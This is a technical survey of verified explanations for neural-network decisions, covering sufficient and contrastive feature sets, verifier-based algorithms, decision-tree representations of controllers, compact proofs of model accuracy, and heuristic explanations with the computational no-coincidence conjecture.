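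## Sets of input features that guarantee a decision

A proof tree gives its reasons in terms of hidden units, such as "z is at least zero", which mean little to someone who wants to know why a network made a particular decision. Reasons in terms of the input are easier to read. A sufficient reason for the decision on an input x is a set S of features such that

∀x′: if x′ agrees with x on every feature in S, then c(x′) = c(x).

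A set S of input features guarantees a decision if holding those features at their current values keeps the decision the same, whatever values the other features take. The set of all features always meets this condition, so only smaller sets are informative. Checking a given S means verifying an ordinary robustness claim in which some inputs are fixed, so any robustness verifier can do it.

The definition in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) lets each free input range over a stated interval. In the altered example network, with the constant 0.75, let both inputs range from −1 to 1. The network gives the wrong label when z = x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.75 and 1.25. At the input (−0.5, 0) the label is right, and one can ask which coordinate guarantees it:

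- With x₁ fixed at −0.5, z is at most 0.5 and the margin is at least 0.25. The set {x₁} is a sufficient reason.
- With x₂ fixed at 0, x₁ can rise to 1, where the margin is −0.25. The set {x₂} is not a sufficient reason.

A contrastive reason is a set of features that can be changed to flip the decision while all other features stay fixed. At (−0.5, 0), changing x₁ alone can flip the label but changing x₂ alone cannot, so {x₁} is also a contrastive reason. One counterexample establishes a contrastive reason, whereas a sufficient reason needs a proof. A reason of either kind is irreducible if removing any feature leaves a set that is no longer a reason of that kind.

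### How each kind of set determines the other

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved that the irreducible sufficient reasons are exactly the irreducible hitting sets of the contrastive reasons, and that the irreducible contrastive reasons are exactly the irreducible hitting sets of the sufficient reasons.

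If some contrastive reason has no features in S, all its features are free, and changing them can flip the decision. If S contains a feature from every contrastive reason, changing the free features cannot flip the decision. Three inputs to the example network show the possible patterns.

| Input | Irreducible sufficient reasons | Irreducible contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0) | {x₁} | {x₁} |
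| (0, 0) | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁} and {x₂} |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | {x₁} and {x₂} | {x₁, x₂} |

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. The tree predicts "skip" for every long text and for short follow-ups by unknown authors, and "read" for everything else. One example is a short text by a known author that starts a new thread and that the person would read at work. The tree predicts "read" for this text, and the paper gives {length, thread} as the only irreducible sufficient reason.

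The duality shows that there is another such set. Changing the length flips the prediction, and so does changing both the thread and the author, but changing only the thread or only the author does not. The contrastive reasons are therefore {length} and {thread, author}, and their irreducible hitting sets are {length, thread} and {length, author}. The second hitting set means that a short text by a known author gets the prediction "read" whether or not it starts a thread.

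The place of reading is in none of these sets. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature belongs to some irreducible sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some irreducible contrastive one, so either list is enough to identify the irrelevant features.

### Freeing features one at a time

The standard way to find an irreducible sufficient reason is the deletion algorithm, which calls a verifier once per feature:

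1. Fix every feature at its current value.
2. Free one feature and run the verifier to find out whether the decision can now change.
3. If it can, fix the feature again permanently. If it cannot, leave the feature free.
4. Repeat for the next feature until every feature has had one test.

At (−0.5, 0), freeing x₁ allows a counterexample, so the algorithm fixes x₁ again. Freeing x₂ does not, so the result is {x₁} after two calls. One test per feature is enough because freeing more features can only add counterexamples, so a feature that was needed early in the run is still needed at the end.

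*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies this algorithm to image classifiers. In its nine-feature example, the algorithm frees six features and keeps features 4, 5 and 8. For each feature it keeps, it also returns a counterexample showing how the decision could change if that feature were freed too.

For a handwritten 2, the VeriX set included white pixels from the digit and some black background pixels. The black pixels on the left and in the middle mattered because the image might be a 0 or a 3 if they were white. A method that cut the image into segments and chose the most prominent ones picked only parts of the stroke.

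Testing each feature separately and then freeing all those that pass is unsound. At (−0.5, −0.5), either coordinate can vary without changing the label while the other stays fixed, but the label can change if both vary.

### Restricting the changes to a distance ε

Letting free features take any value often makes the claim too hard to verify. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) therefore considers only inputs within a distance ε of the original. It proves that the duality still holds and the deletion algorithm still works, so any sound and complete robustness verifier that can hold chosen inputs fixed can also find sufficient reasons.

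The answer now depends on ε. For the example input (−0.5, 0), with each coordinate free to move by up to ε inside the range from −1 to 1:

| ε | Irreducible sufficient reasons |
|---|---|
| below 0.625 | the empty set |
| from 0.625 to just below 1.25 | {x₁} and {x₂} |
| 1.25 or more | {x₁} |

The empty set means that the network is robust at that distance, so no feature needs fixing.

If changing a set of features can flip the decision within distance ε, changing the same set can also flip it within any larger distance. The number of irreducible sufficient reasons can still fall as ε grows. Here it falls from two to one, contrary to Huang and Marques-Silva's statement that it never falls.

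### Irreducible sets and smallest sets

An irreducible set can be much larger than the smallest one. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" if feature 1 is on or if features 2 to 100 are all on. For an input with every feature on, fixing feature 1 is enough to guarantee a "yes". But if the deletion algorithm frees feature 1 first, it must keep the other 99 fixed.

The order of testing also has a large effect in practice. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* compares several orders on a 100-ReLU network that classifies GTSRB traffic signs. VeriX's order gave sets averaging 852 pixels, while starting with the pixels whose changes left the highest lower bound on the margin gave sets averaging 287.

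Finding a set of the smallest size is a harder problem. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, analysed it for ReLU networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1:

| Question | Prefix | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | ∀x′ | co-NP-complete |
| Can changing at most k features flip the decision? | ∃x′ | NP-complete |
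| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | ∃S ∀x′ | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

In the game for the last question, the claimant names a set of features before the challenger names an input. The claim that every input has a sufficient reason with at most k features adds a ∀ over inputs in front of that question's quantifiers. A program that returned such a set for each input would be a response function for this claim.

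The duality gives a practical way to find a smallest sufficient reason, because it is a smallest hitting set of all the contrastive reasons. For the short text above, suppose the only contrastive reason found so far is {length}. The smallest set that hits it is {length}, but a verifier shows that changing the thread and author together can still flip the prediction, so {thread, author} is also a contrastive reason. No single feature hits both contrastive reasons, so the next candidate must have two features, such as {length, thread}. This set passes the verifier's check and is therefore a smallest sufficient reason.

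According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), finding a smallest sufficient reason by computing a smallest hitting set is often more efficient than searching for it directly. Computing a smallest hitting set is itself NP-hard, but existing optimisation programs can often do it.

### Reducing the number and cost of verifier calls

In 2023, methods without a distance limit could handle networks with a few tens of ReLUs. That year, Huang and Marques-Silva used a distance limit to compute sufficient reasons for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. Each set took five calls to Marabou, one per input. Images need hundreds of calls, and later work has tried to reduce the computation per call or test many features at once.

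*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed for each verifier call by merging hidden units that behave alike. The smaller network returns an interval for each score that contains the original network's score. A set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original.

A set of features that guarantees the original network's decision may still fail the check on a merged network. In a three-input example, fixing feature 3 alone is enough for the original network, but merging three hidden units makes the score intervals overlap, and the check fails. Merging only two of the units separates the intervals again, and the check succeeds. The algorithm restores units in this way whenever a failed check produces no real counterexample.

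This cut computing time by 41% on MNIST digits, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on GTSRB. With a limit of 100 seconds per MNIST digit, the average set had 204 of the 784 pixels, compared with 409 for ordinary deletion.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses CROWN's linear lower bound on the margin to free many features at once. For each feature, it computes the most that changing that feature can lower the bound. Because the bound is linear, these reductions add up, so a group of features is safe to free if its reductions total less than the bound's value at the given input.

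For the example input (−0.5, 0) with ε = 0.75, z is at most 1, so h₂ is 0 and

m ≥ 0.75 − (z + 1.75)/2.75.

This is about 0.30 at the given input, and raising either coordinate by 0.75 uses up about 0.27 of it. The bound therefore allows one coordinate to vary but not both, which is correct at this distance. With many classes, each has its own limit on the total amount used, and finding the largest safe group of features is NP-hard. A simple greedy choice came within about nine features of the largest group on average and was at least nine times faster.

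On a convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.05, FAME followed by an exact check produced sets averaging 114 pixels in 34 seconds. VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, produced sets averaging 160 pixels in 57 seconds. Without the exact check, FAME took under six seconds and its sets averaged 122 pixels.

On a fully connected GTSRB network, FAME with the exact check produced larger sets than VeriX+, averaging 333 features against 313, but it was six times faster. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced the first formal sets for a ResNet, a deeper type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Exact methods are intractable at that scale, so these sets are guaranteed to be sufficient but may contain unnecessary features.

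### Timeouts on larger networks

If the verifier times out on a feature, the deletion algorithm can keep that feature. The final set is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary. Timeouts are common on large networks. For the image classifier CNN-7, which has about 230,000 ReLUs, ordinary deletion took almost four hours per MNIST digit and kept 452 pixels on average. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* reports that deletion found no counterexamples, so it kept all of those pixels because of timeouts.

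The paper's method, FaVeX, puts such features in a separate group of unknowns and lets them vary in all later tests. The attack can then change more features, so it finds more counterexamples. FaVeX also reuses the case splits from one test in the next and starts each attack from the previous attack's best attempt.

| ReLUs in network | Data and ε | Features in set | Of these, unknown | Time per image |
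|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | MNIST, 0.1 | 71 | – | 21 s |
| 100 | MNIST, 0.2 | 83 | – | 48 s |
| 100 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 204 | – | 14 s |
| about 25,000 | MNIST, 0.25 | 255 | 94 | 10 min |
| about 230,000 | MNIST, 0.25 | 457 | 249 | 74 min |
| about 230,000 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 733 | 266 | 109 min |

The table gives no unknowns for the two fully connected networks because their results come from ordinary deletion with FaVeX's faster search. On the 20-ReLU network, testing pixels one by one with the same verifier took 183 seconds instead of 21. The figures for the largest network are averages over only three images.

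A counterexample found this way does not prove that a feature is needed, because it may also change unknown features. In the paper's nine-feature example, a classifier for breast cancer data, ordinary deletion kept features 6, 7 and 9 and proved that feature 8 could vary. When feature 7 was treated as unknown and free to change, the verifier found a counterexample for feature 8, and the set grew to 6, 7, 8 and 9. The ordinary run had already shown that feature 8 can be removed from this set.

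### Comparison with heuristic attributions

The most widely used explanation methods, such as LIME and SHAP, fit a simple model near the input and score each feature's importance. Other methods use the network's gradient, which is zero in both coordinates at the example input (−0.5, 0) and so cannot distinguish x₁, which guarantees the label, from x₂, which does not.

Anchors and SIS return sets of features, as the formal methods do, but they test sufficiency by sampling. With x₂ fixed at 0 and x₁ chosen at random, the example network keeps its label 87.5% of the time, so a few samples could wrongly suggest that {x₂} is sufficient. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* reports how often each method's sets were sufficient, over 100 images per data set, and the average time per image.

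| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.6 s | 3%, 1.2 s | 17%, 0.1 s |
| SIS | 22%, 323 s | 0%, 554 s | 6%, 95 s |
| Verified, with merged units | 100%, 122 s | 100%, 1,181 s | 100%, 10,235 s |

The test is strict, since a single counterexample makes a set insufficient, and Anchors is designed to find only sets that are almost sufficient. The percentages show that these sets cannot be treated as guarantees, but not how often an ordinary change to the image would flip the decision. Anchors was at least hundreds of times faster than the verified method, but SIS was slower than the verified method on MNIST.

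Wu and colleagues, who developed VeriX, give a medical example in which the difference would matter. If a skin diagnosis is explained by the patient's lesions alone, but patients with similar lesions and different skin tones receive different diagnoses, the explanation hides a bias. If skin tone is one of the model's features and can change the diagnosis by itself, every sufficient reason must include it.

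The two approaches sometimes give similar results. Ignatiev and colleagues found a strong correlation between contrastive reasons and SHAP's scores. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites studies in which sets of this kind helped people predict a model's behaviour better than scores did. One of those studies introduced Anchors, which gives no formal guarantee, so the benefit does not depend on having one.

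### Size, distance and unrealistic inputs

Critics object that these sets are often too large to be informative. A set of 457 pixels covers 58% of an MNIST image, and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* describes an ordinary set for CNN-7 as too large to be meaningful. Timeouts and a poor testing order cause some of the excess, and better tools can reduce it. But sets for the 20-ReLU network still averaged 71 pixels, so faster verification alone will not produce short explanations of images. The objection is much weaker for a model with five inputs, such as ACAS Xu.

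One response is to require only that the decision stays the same with a stated probability when the free features follow a given distribution. This can shrink the sets, but the deletion algorithm no longer works reliably. The example network labels the point (0.3, 0.3) correctly. If the required probability is 80%, the empty set qualifies, because the label is right 87.5% of the time when both coordinates are random. When only one coordinate is fixed at 0.3, the label is right 75% of the time. The algorithm starts with both fixed, cannot free either one, and returns both.

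*Unifying Formal Explanations* reports that finding an irreducible set of this probabilistic kind is NP-hard even for decision trees. It also proves that averaging the probability over all inputs makes the problem easy for any model and a fixed data set. Fixing another feature then never lowers the average. But the resulting set shows which features matter across the data set, and these may differ from the ones that matter for a single decision.

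The set depends on ε, which is a problem when there is no reason to prefer one value. If a network is robust at ε, the set is empty, so researchers have to increase ε until the decision can change. For example, the CNN-7 experiments on MNIST used ε = 0.25 for a network trained to resist changes of 0.2. When ε matches a known sensor error, the set is easy to interpret as the readings that must be exact. Otherwise, reporting the sets for several values of ε, as in the table for (−0.5, 0), is more honest than reporting one.

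Sufficient reasons must also guarantee the decision for inputs that could never occur. A loan model's set might have to include the applicant's age only because a counterexample combines an age of 20 with 30 years of employment. The set may therefore include more features than realistic inputs require, but its guarantee still holds for those inputs. Contrastive reasons can be misleading, because the change that flips the decision may be impossible. Anyone who plans to act on a contrastive reason, such as a rejected applicant, needs to check that the counterexample behind it describes a possible case.

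## Whether a proof or a winning strategy explains a network

Sufficient reasons guarantee a decision without showing how the network reaches it, and a verifier's proof may show only that no counterexample exists. A winning strategy seems to offer more, because it contains a reply to each challenge. One can argue from this that a strategy explains why a claim holds:

1. A winning strategy has a reply to every challenge.
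2. Whatever has a reply to every "what if" question shows why the claim holds.
3. People can write the strategy down and understand it.
4. Therefore, a winning strategy explains why the claim holds.

The first premise is true by definition, but it covers only the challenges named in the claim. A strategy for steering a car against gusts doesn't show what would happen on a narrower road or with a differently trained network. The other two premises are less secure.

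### Replies without reasons

Someone who understands why a claim holds can usually answer questions about particular cases, but a student who has memorised the answers to an exam can also answer every question on it without understanding the subject. Similarly, a proof can show that a claim holds without explaining why. Running a network on each of a million permitted inputs proves a claim about all of them, but a reader learns only that there are no exceptions.

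Two strategies can also win the same game for different reasons. Suppose a car can avoid any obstacle either by braking or by moving into a lane that is always empty. One winning strategy uses the brakes and another uses the empty lane, but the car could still avoid every obstacle if it lost either option. Even when two strategies win for the same reason, one may make that reason easier to see. In the example network, the winning rule x₂ = 1 − x₁ suggests that the margin depends only on the sum of the inputs, while the winning rule with two fixed replies does not.

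A strategy need not describe the network's mechanism either. A claim about inputs and outputs depends only on the function the network computes, so two networks that compute the same function have the same winning strategies. Adding the clipping unit described earlier to the example network changes how it computes the margin but not the margin itself. No strategy can reveal this change, though a proof tree can because it refers to hidden units.

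The response function may itself be an opaque network, like Daggitt and colleagues' steering network. The verifier guarantees that the network's replies meet the specification, but understanding those replies is as hard as understanding the network.

These cases show that we cannot always infer reasons from a strategy's replies. The inference is more plausible when the strategy is short and refers to the quantity the claim depends on, as x₂ = 1 − x₁ does.

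### Strategies as decision trees

Whether people can understand a strategy depends partly on how it is written down. Programs that build controllers automatically usually produce a table with one row per state, and these tables can have millions of rows. Researchers make them easier to read by turning them into decision trees, in which each internal node tests a property of the state and each leaf gives an action.

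*Strategy Representation by Decision Trees in Reactive Synthesis* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2018) uses decision trees to represent strategies for two-player games. The trees reproduce each strategy exactly, because one wrong move can lose a game. In one set of games, a controller fills and empties washing tanks. For the 394 of these games that the controller could win, the tree was always smaller than a binary decision diagram, the usual compact format, and averaged 24% of its size. With two tanks and a short emptying delay, the tree was small enough to read, and changing the filling delay altered only two numbers in it.

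In the other 12 games the controller loses, and the tree describes how its opponent wins. For a system with six tanks and 27,412 states, the tree had six decisions and the diagram had 419. An option that joins several tests with "or" cut the tree to a single node, but a reader still has to read all six tests.

The number of nodes in a decision tree is an imperfect measure of its readability. In *Strategy Representation by Decision Trees with Linear Classifiers*, Ashok, Brázdil and colleagues (2019) shrink trees by allowing tests on weighted sums of variables. One of their examples is a controller that handles requests on two channels, A and B. It answers B when B has more requests waiting, waits when both queues are empty, and otherwise answers A. A single comparison of the two queue lengths captures most of this rule, whereas tests on one queue at a time need several branches. But a single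 node that tests a weighted sum of ten variables would be hard to interpret.

*Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes the choice as a balance between the complexity of the tests and the size of the tree. It also gives the example of a strategy that repeats one move N times before switching. An ordinary finite-state machine needs N + 1 memory states for this, but a format that includes counters can express it with one.

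Published decision trees for controllers vary widely in size. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) obtained trees with fewer than ten decisions for five of its ten case studies by choosing freely among the permitted actions in each state. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results for 25 controllers. The median tree has 240 decisions, eight trees have more than 1,000, and only two have fewer than 20. The paper's own format merges identical branches, which reduces the size greatly in a few cases but by only 16% on average.

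| Controller | States | Decisions in tree | Decisions after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireWire protocol | 610 | 12 | 12 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 493 | 476 |
| Ten rooms | 26,244 | 8,648 | 344 |
| Traffic | 16,639,662 | 6,286 | 2,350 |
| Mutual exclusion, five processes | 303,427 | 85,685 | 72,192 |

In *dtControl 2+ε*, Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) get much smaller trees by leaving out decisions that hardly matter. Their controllers face chance instead of an opponent. In one example, a robot crosses a hillside grid to reach a repair site, and each move has a 10% chance of sliding it south instead. An exact tree for the best strategy has 33 nodes. Omitting irrelevant states, such as those the robot never visits, reduces it to 21 nodes without loss. Allowing the chance of success to fall by up to 0.001 reduces it to five nodes, which send the robot up to the top edge, then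 right to the side, then down.

Kinská and colleagues count a tree as explainable if it has at most 15 nodes, including leaves. The trees for 15 of their 38 benchmarks met this limit with no loss of performance. The number rose to 28 with a permitted loss of 0.000001, and to 30 with a permitted loss of 0.01.

When some loss is permitted, an explanation can leave out cases that rarely arise by chance. This does not work for a claim that must hold against every challenge, because a challenger would deliberately choose the omitted cases.

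Another of their benchmarks shows that a strategy can fail to explain an outcome. Ten processes hold tokens, and a scheduler decides which process passes its token to a neighbour next. The aim is to end with a single token. An earlier version of the tool produced a tree with 1,317 nodes for the scheduler, but the processes reach a single token with probability 1 whatever the scheduler does. The tree described choices that don't affect this outcome, and the explanation lies in the rules for passing tokens.

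These experiments measured the size of trees but did not test whether readers understood the controllers better. They also concern finite systems, whereas proofs about neural networks can be far longer, as Isac and colleagues' ACAS Xu proofs were even after trimming. People can often write down a strategy or proof, but it may still be hard to read.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding a network makes proofs about it shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks gave the correct answer for 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

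Each proof establishes a lower bound on the network's accuracy, which is weaker than a claim about every input. A program computes a number from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

The researchers examined the weights and found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The calculation must use the worst possible value for anything a proof leaves unexplained. The table shows averages for some of the strategies. "Unexplained dimensions" are the free parameters still needed to describe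 the network's behaviour, given the structure that the proof uses.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Subcubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Subcubic, simplified attention | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| Quadratic attention | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on every such sequence that can be made from an input's numbers while keeping its largest and last number, it is also right on that input. This makes the proof about four million times shorter than the brute-force check and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The advantage grows with input length. According to the formulas for proof length, going from four numbers to five makes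 the brute-force proof about 80 times longer but the cubic proof only about 1.6 times longer.

Shorter proofs replace more of the calculation with worst cases, so their guarantees are weaker. Understanding the network can recover some of the loss. For example, suppose a proof needs the lowest value of y + (z − y), where y lies between 0 and 1 and z between −0.1 and 0.1. Bounding the two terms separately gives 0 − 1.1 = −1.1, the same kind of error that interval arithmetic makes. If one knows that the second term depends mainly on y, one can move its average over z, which is −y, into the first term. The terms become 0 and z, which gives the exact bound of −0.1. This technique raised the subcubic proof's guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% at about the same length.

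Guarantees were also stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely, even among proofs of similar length. This supports the idea that a short proof with a tight bound is a sign of a good explanation. But the relationship was loose, and even in the clearest case, the closeness of the match accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

Gross and colleagues understood the network before they wrote the proofs, and they say the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. The main obstacle was the build-up of small errors. Approximating the whole attention calculation by a simple formula causes little error. Approximating each matrix in the calculation separately also causes only small errors, but the proof has to allow for their worst combination. This makes the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee is useless.

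*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a test for explanations of a network's mechanism, with the tightness of the bound measuring accuracy and the length of the proof measuring simplicity. Applying the test has so far required people to write a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this using a crosscoder, a learned dictionary that describes activity in several layers with one list of features. The proof bounds the dictionary's error layer by layer:

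new error ≤ K · (previous error) + error added in this layer,

where K is the layer's Lipschitz bound. If K is 2, an error can grow 16-fold over four layers.

The researchers tested the method on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. The guarantee was vacuous for the whole model but not for a single feedforward layer. Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same unit, so the team trained crosscoders to avoid this. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved 63% of the full dictionary's benefit with such a crosscoder, compared with 10% with an ordinary one. The paper also cites a more encouraging 2025 result by Wilson Wu and colleagues, who studied networks trained on group operations and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length.

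### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, drew a more pessimistic lesson from it. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that play no role in its behaviour. Showing that such interactions have no pattern is often much harder than finding a pattern.

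ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead, which are best guesses made by assuming there is no structure except what somebody has pointed out. For example, if we treat the digits of π as random, we predict that one in ten is a zero. The guess can change when someone finds more structure. For the transformers that pick the largest number, Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic explanation that roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees did.

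To judge such explanations, ARC adds up two quantities, both measured in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

A result with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. The surprise of the explanation counts the details that just happen to be as it describes. The remaining surprise measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation.

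ARC illustrates this with a logical circuit that has eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs "true". With no explanation, each of the 256 input combinations has an even chance of giving "true", so the total surprise is 256 bits. The circuit ends in an OR gate, which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. Noting this takes one bit and reduces the surprise to 106.25 bits. Further patterns connect the top and bottom halves of the circuit.

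| What the explanation points out | Surprise of explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates match | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, AND in one half is always OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With all these patterns, the bottom half is the negation of the top half. Either a statement or its negation is always true, so the circuit always outputs "true". Only the last explanation is also a proof.

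This measure shows the flaw in proof by exhaustive cases. A list of 256 separate results takes as many bits to state as it removes, so it explains nothing unless no shorter account exists. ARC accepts that a lookup table may be the best explanation of some behaviour, such as a network's memory of unrelated facts.

In later work, ARC no longer expects people to understand the explanations. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. An algorithm would use it to estimate the network's average output. ARC wants the estimate to be at least as accurate as one from random sampling with similar computing time.

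Such estimates would be most useful for rare events. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10^18 trials to see the disaster once. Someone who knows that the disaster requires these three independent conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million trials in total, and multiply the results.

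In 2025, ARC made progress on networks much simpler than those in use. It reported a method that matches sampling for random networks with several layers, and supported it with experiments and a proof sketch. It also had a partial solution for two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

This programme depends on surprising behaviour having a findable reason. In 2025 Eric Neyman of ARC turned that assumption into a mathematical statement, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, set out its terms. The conjecture concerns random reversible circuits C, which take 3n bits and return 3n bits, and a universal property P:

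P(C): for every input that ends in n zeros, the output does not end in n zeros.

The conjecture is that there exists a polynomial-time checking program V such that

- for every circuit C with property P, there exists an explanation π for which V accepts (C, π), and
- for 99% of random circuits, there is no π for which V accepts (C, π).

The first condition has the prefix ∀C ∃π, so a function that returns a suitable explanation for each circuit would be a response function.

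Property P is extremely rare. If n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. If the outputs are independent, the chance of getting none is about e^(−1024), or 10^(−445). The conjecture implies that a circuit with property P has some structure that a short explanation can describe.

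An accepted explanation is not a proof of P. If V accepted 1% of random circuits, almost all of the accepted circuits would lack P, and acceptance would show only that a circuit has a feature that at least 99% of random circuits lack. Because V may accept some circuits that lack P, the conjecture is weaker than a claim that every circuit with P has a short proof of it. If NP equalled co-NP, every circuit with P would have such a proof and the conjecture would be true, so disproving the conjecture would also prove that NP and co-NP differ.

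Dunbar and Aaronson proposed a version for neural networks. They first asked when a network with random weights behaves like a random function. For very wide networks, they showed that the outputs on different inputs become nearly independent as depth increases if and only if the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU does so only if about 0.4 is subtracted from its output.

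Their conjecture is about random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, n units per layer and a depth proportional to log n. A network has the relevant property if none of the 2^n inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n values are all negative. As before, the conjecture is that some polynomial-time program accepts a short explanation for every network with the property and accepts no explanation for 99% of random networks.

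However, this property does not seem rare as stated. Each of the 2^n inputs has a 1 in 2^n chance of an all-negative output, so the expected number of such outputs is one. If the outputs behave independently, about 1/e, or 37%, of random networks have none, and no program could accept all of them while rejecting 99% of random networks. Requiring only the first n/2 outputs to be negative would fix this. For n = 20, the expected number of such inputs is then 1,024, and the chance of none is tiny.

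Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They note that the dependence between outputs is only polynomially small in their results, whereas it is exponentially small for random circuits. A proof of either conjecture would still leave the question open for trained networks, because training selects their weights for a purpose.

### When to demand proof

The case for proof is strongest when somebody wants the claim to fail. A heuristic explanation ignores any structure that nobody has pointed out, and a supplier who plants a backdoor will try to keep it hidden. A failed proof also does less harm than a failed estimate, because the user knows that the question is still open. A heuristic explanation that misses something still produces a number, with no warning that it is wrong.

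ARC hopes to reduce this risk by building the explanation while the network trains, so that the explanation can record how any unusual structure arose. But ARC does not require the estimating algorithm to be able to check the explanation, so users would have to trust whoever trained and explained the network. With a certificate, users can do the check themselves.

One argument for accepting estimates instead of proofs is that the proofs so far have given weak guarantees. Even for a one-layer transformer, the shorter proofs guaranteed much less than the model's true accuracy, and for a model with 33 million parameters the guarantee was vacuous. A standard that no large system can meet does not help someone choose between two such systems, but a good estimate might. Some safety questions also concern the probability of failure, and it may be impossible to prove that a system never fails because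 it sometimes does.

Engineers can sometimes separate the guarantee from the explanation. In the hillside example, they could run the exact controller and use the five-node tree only to understand its general plan. The tree can then leave out rare cases without making the robot less safe.
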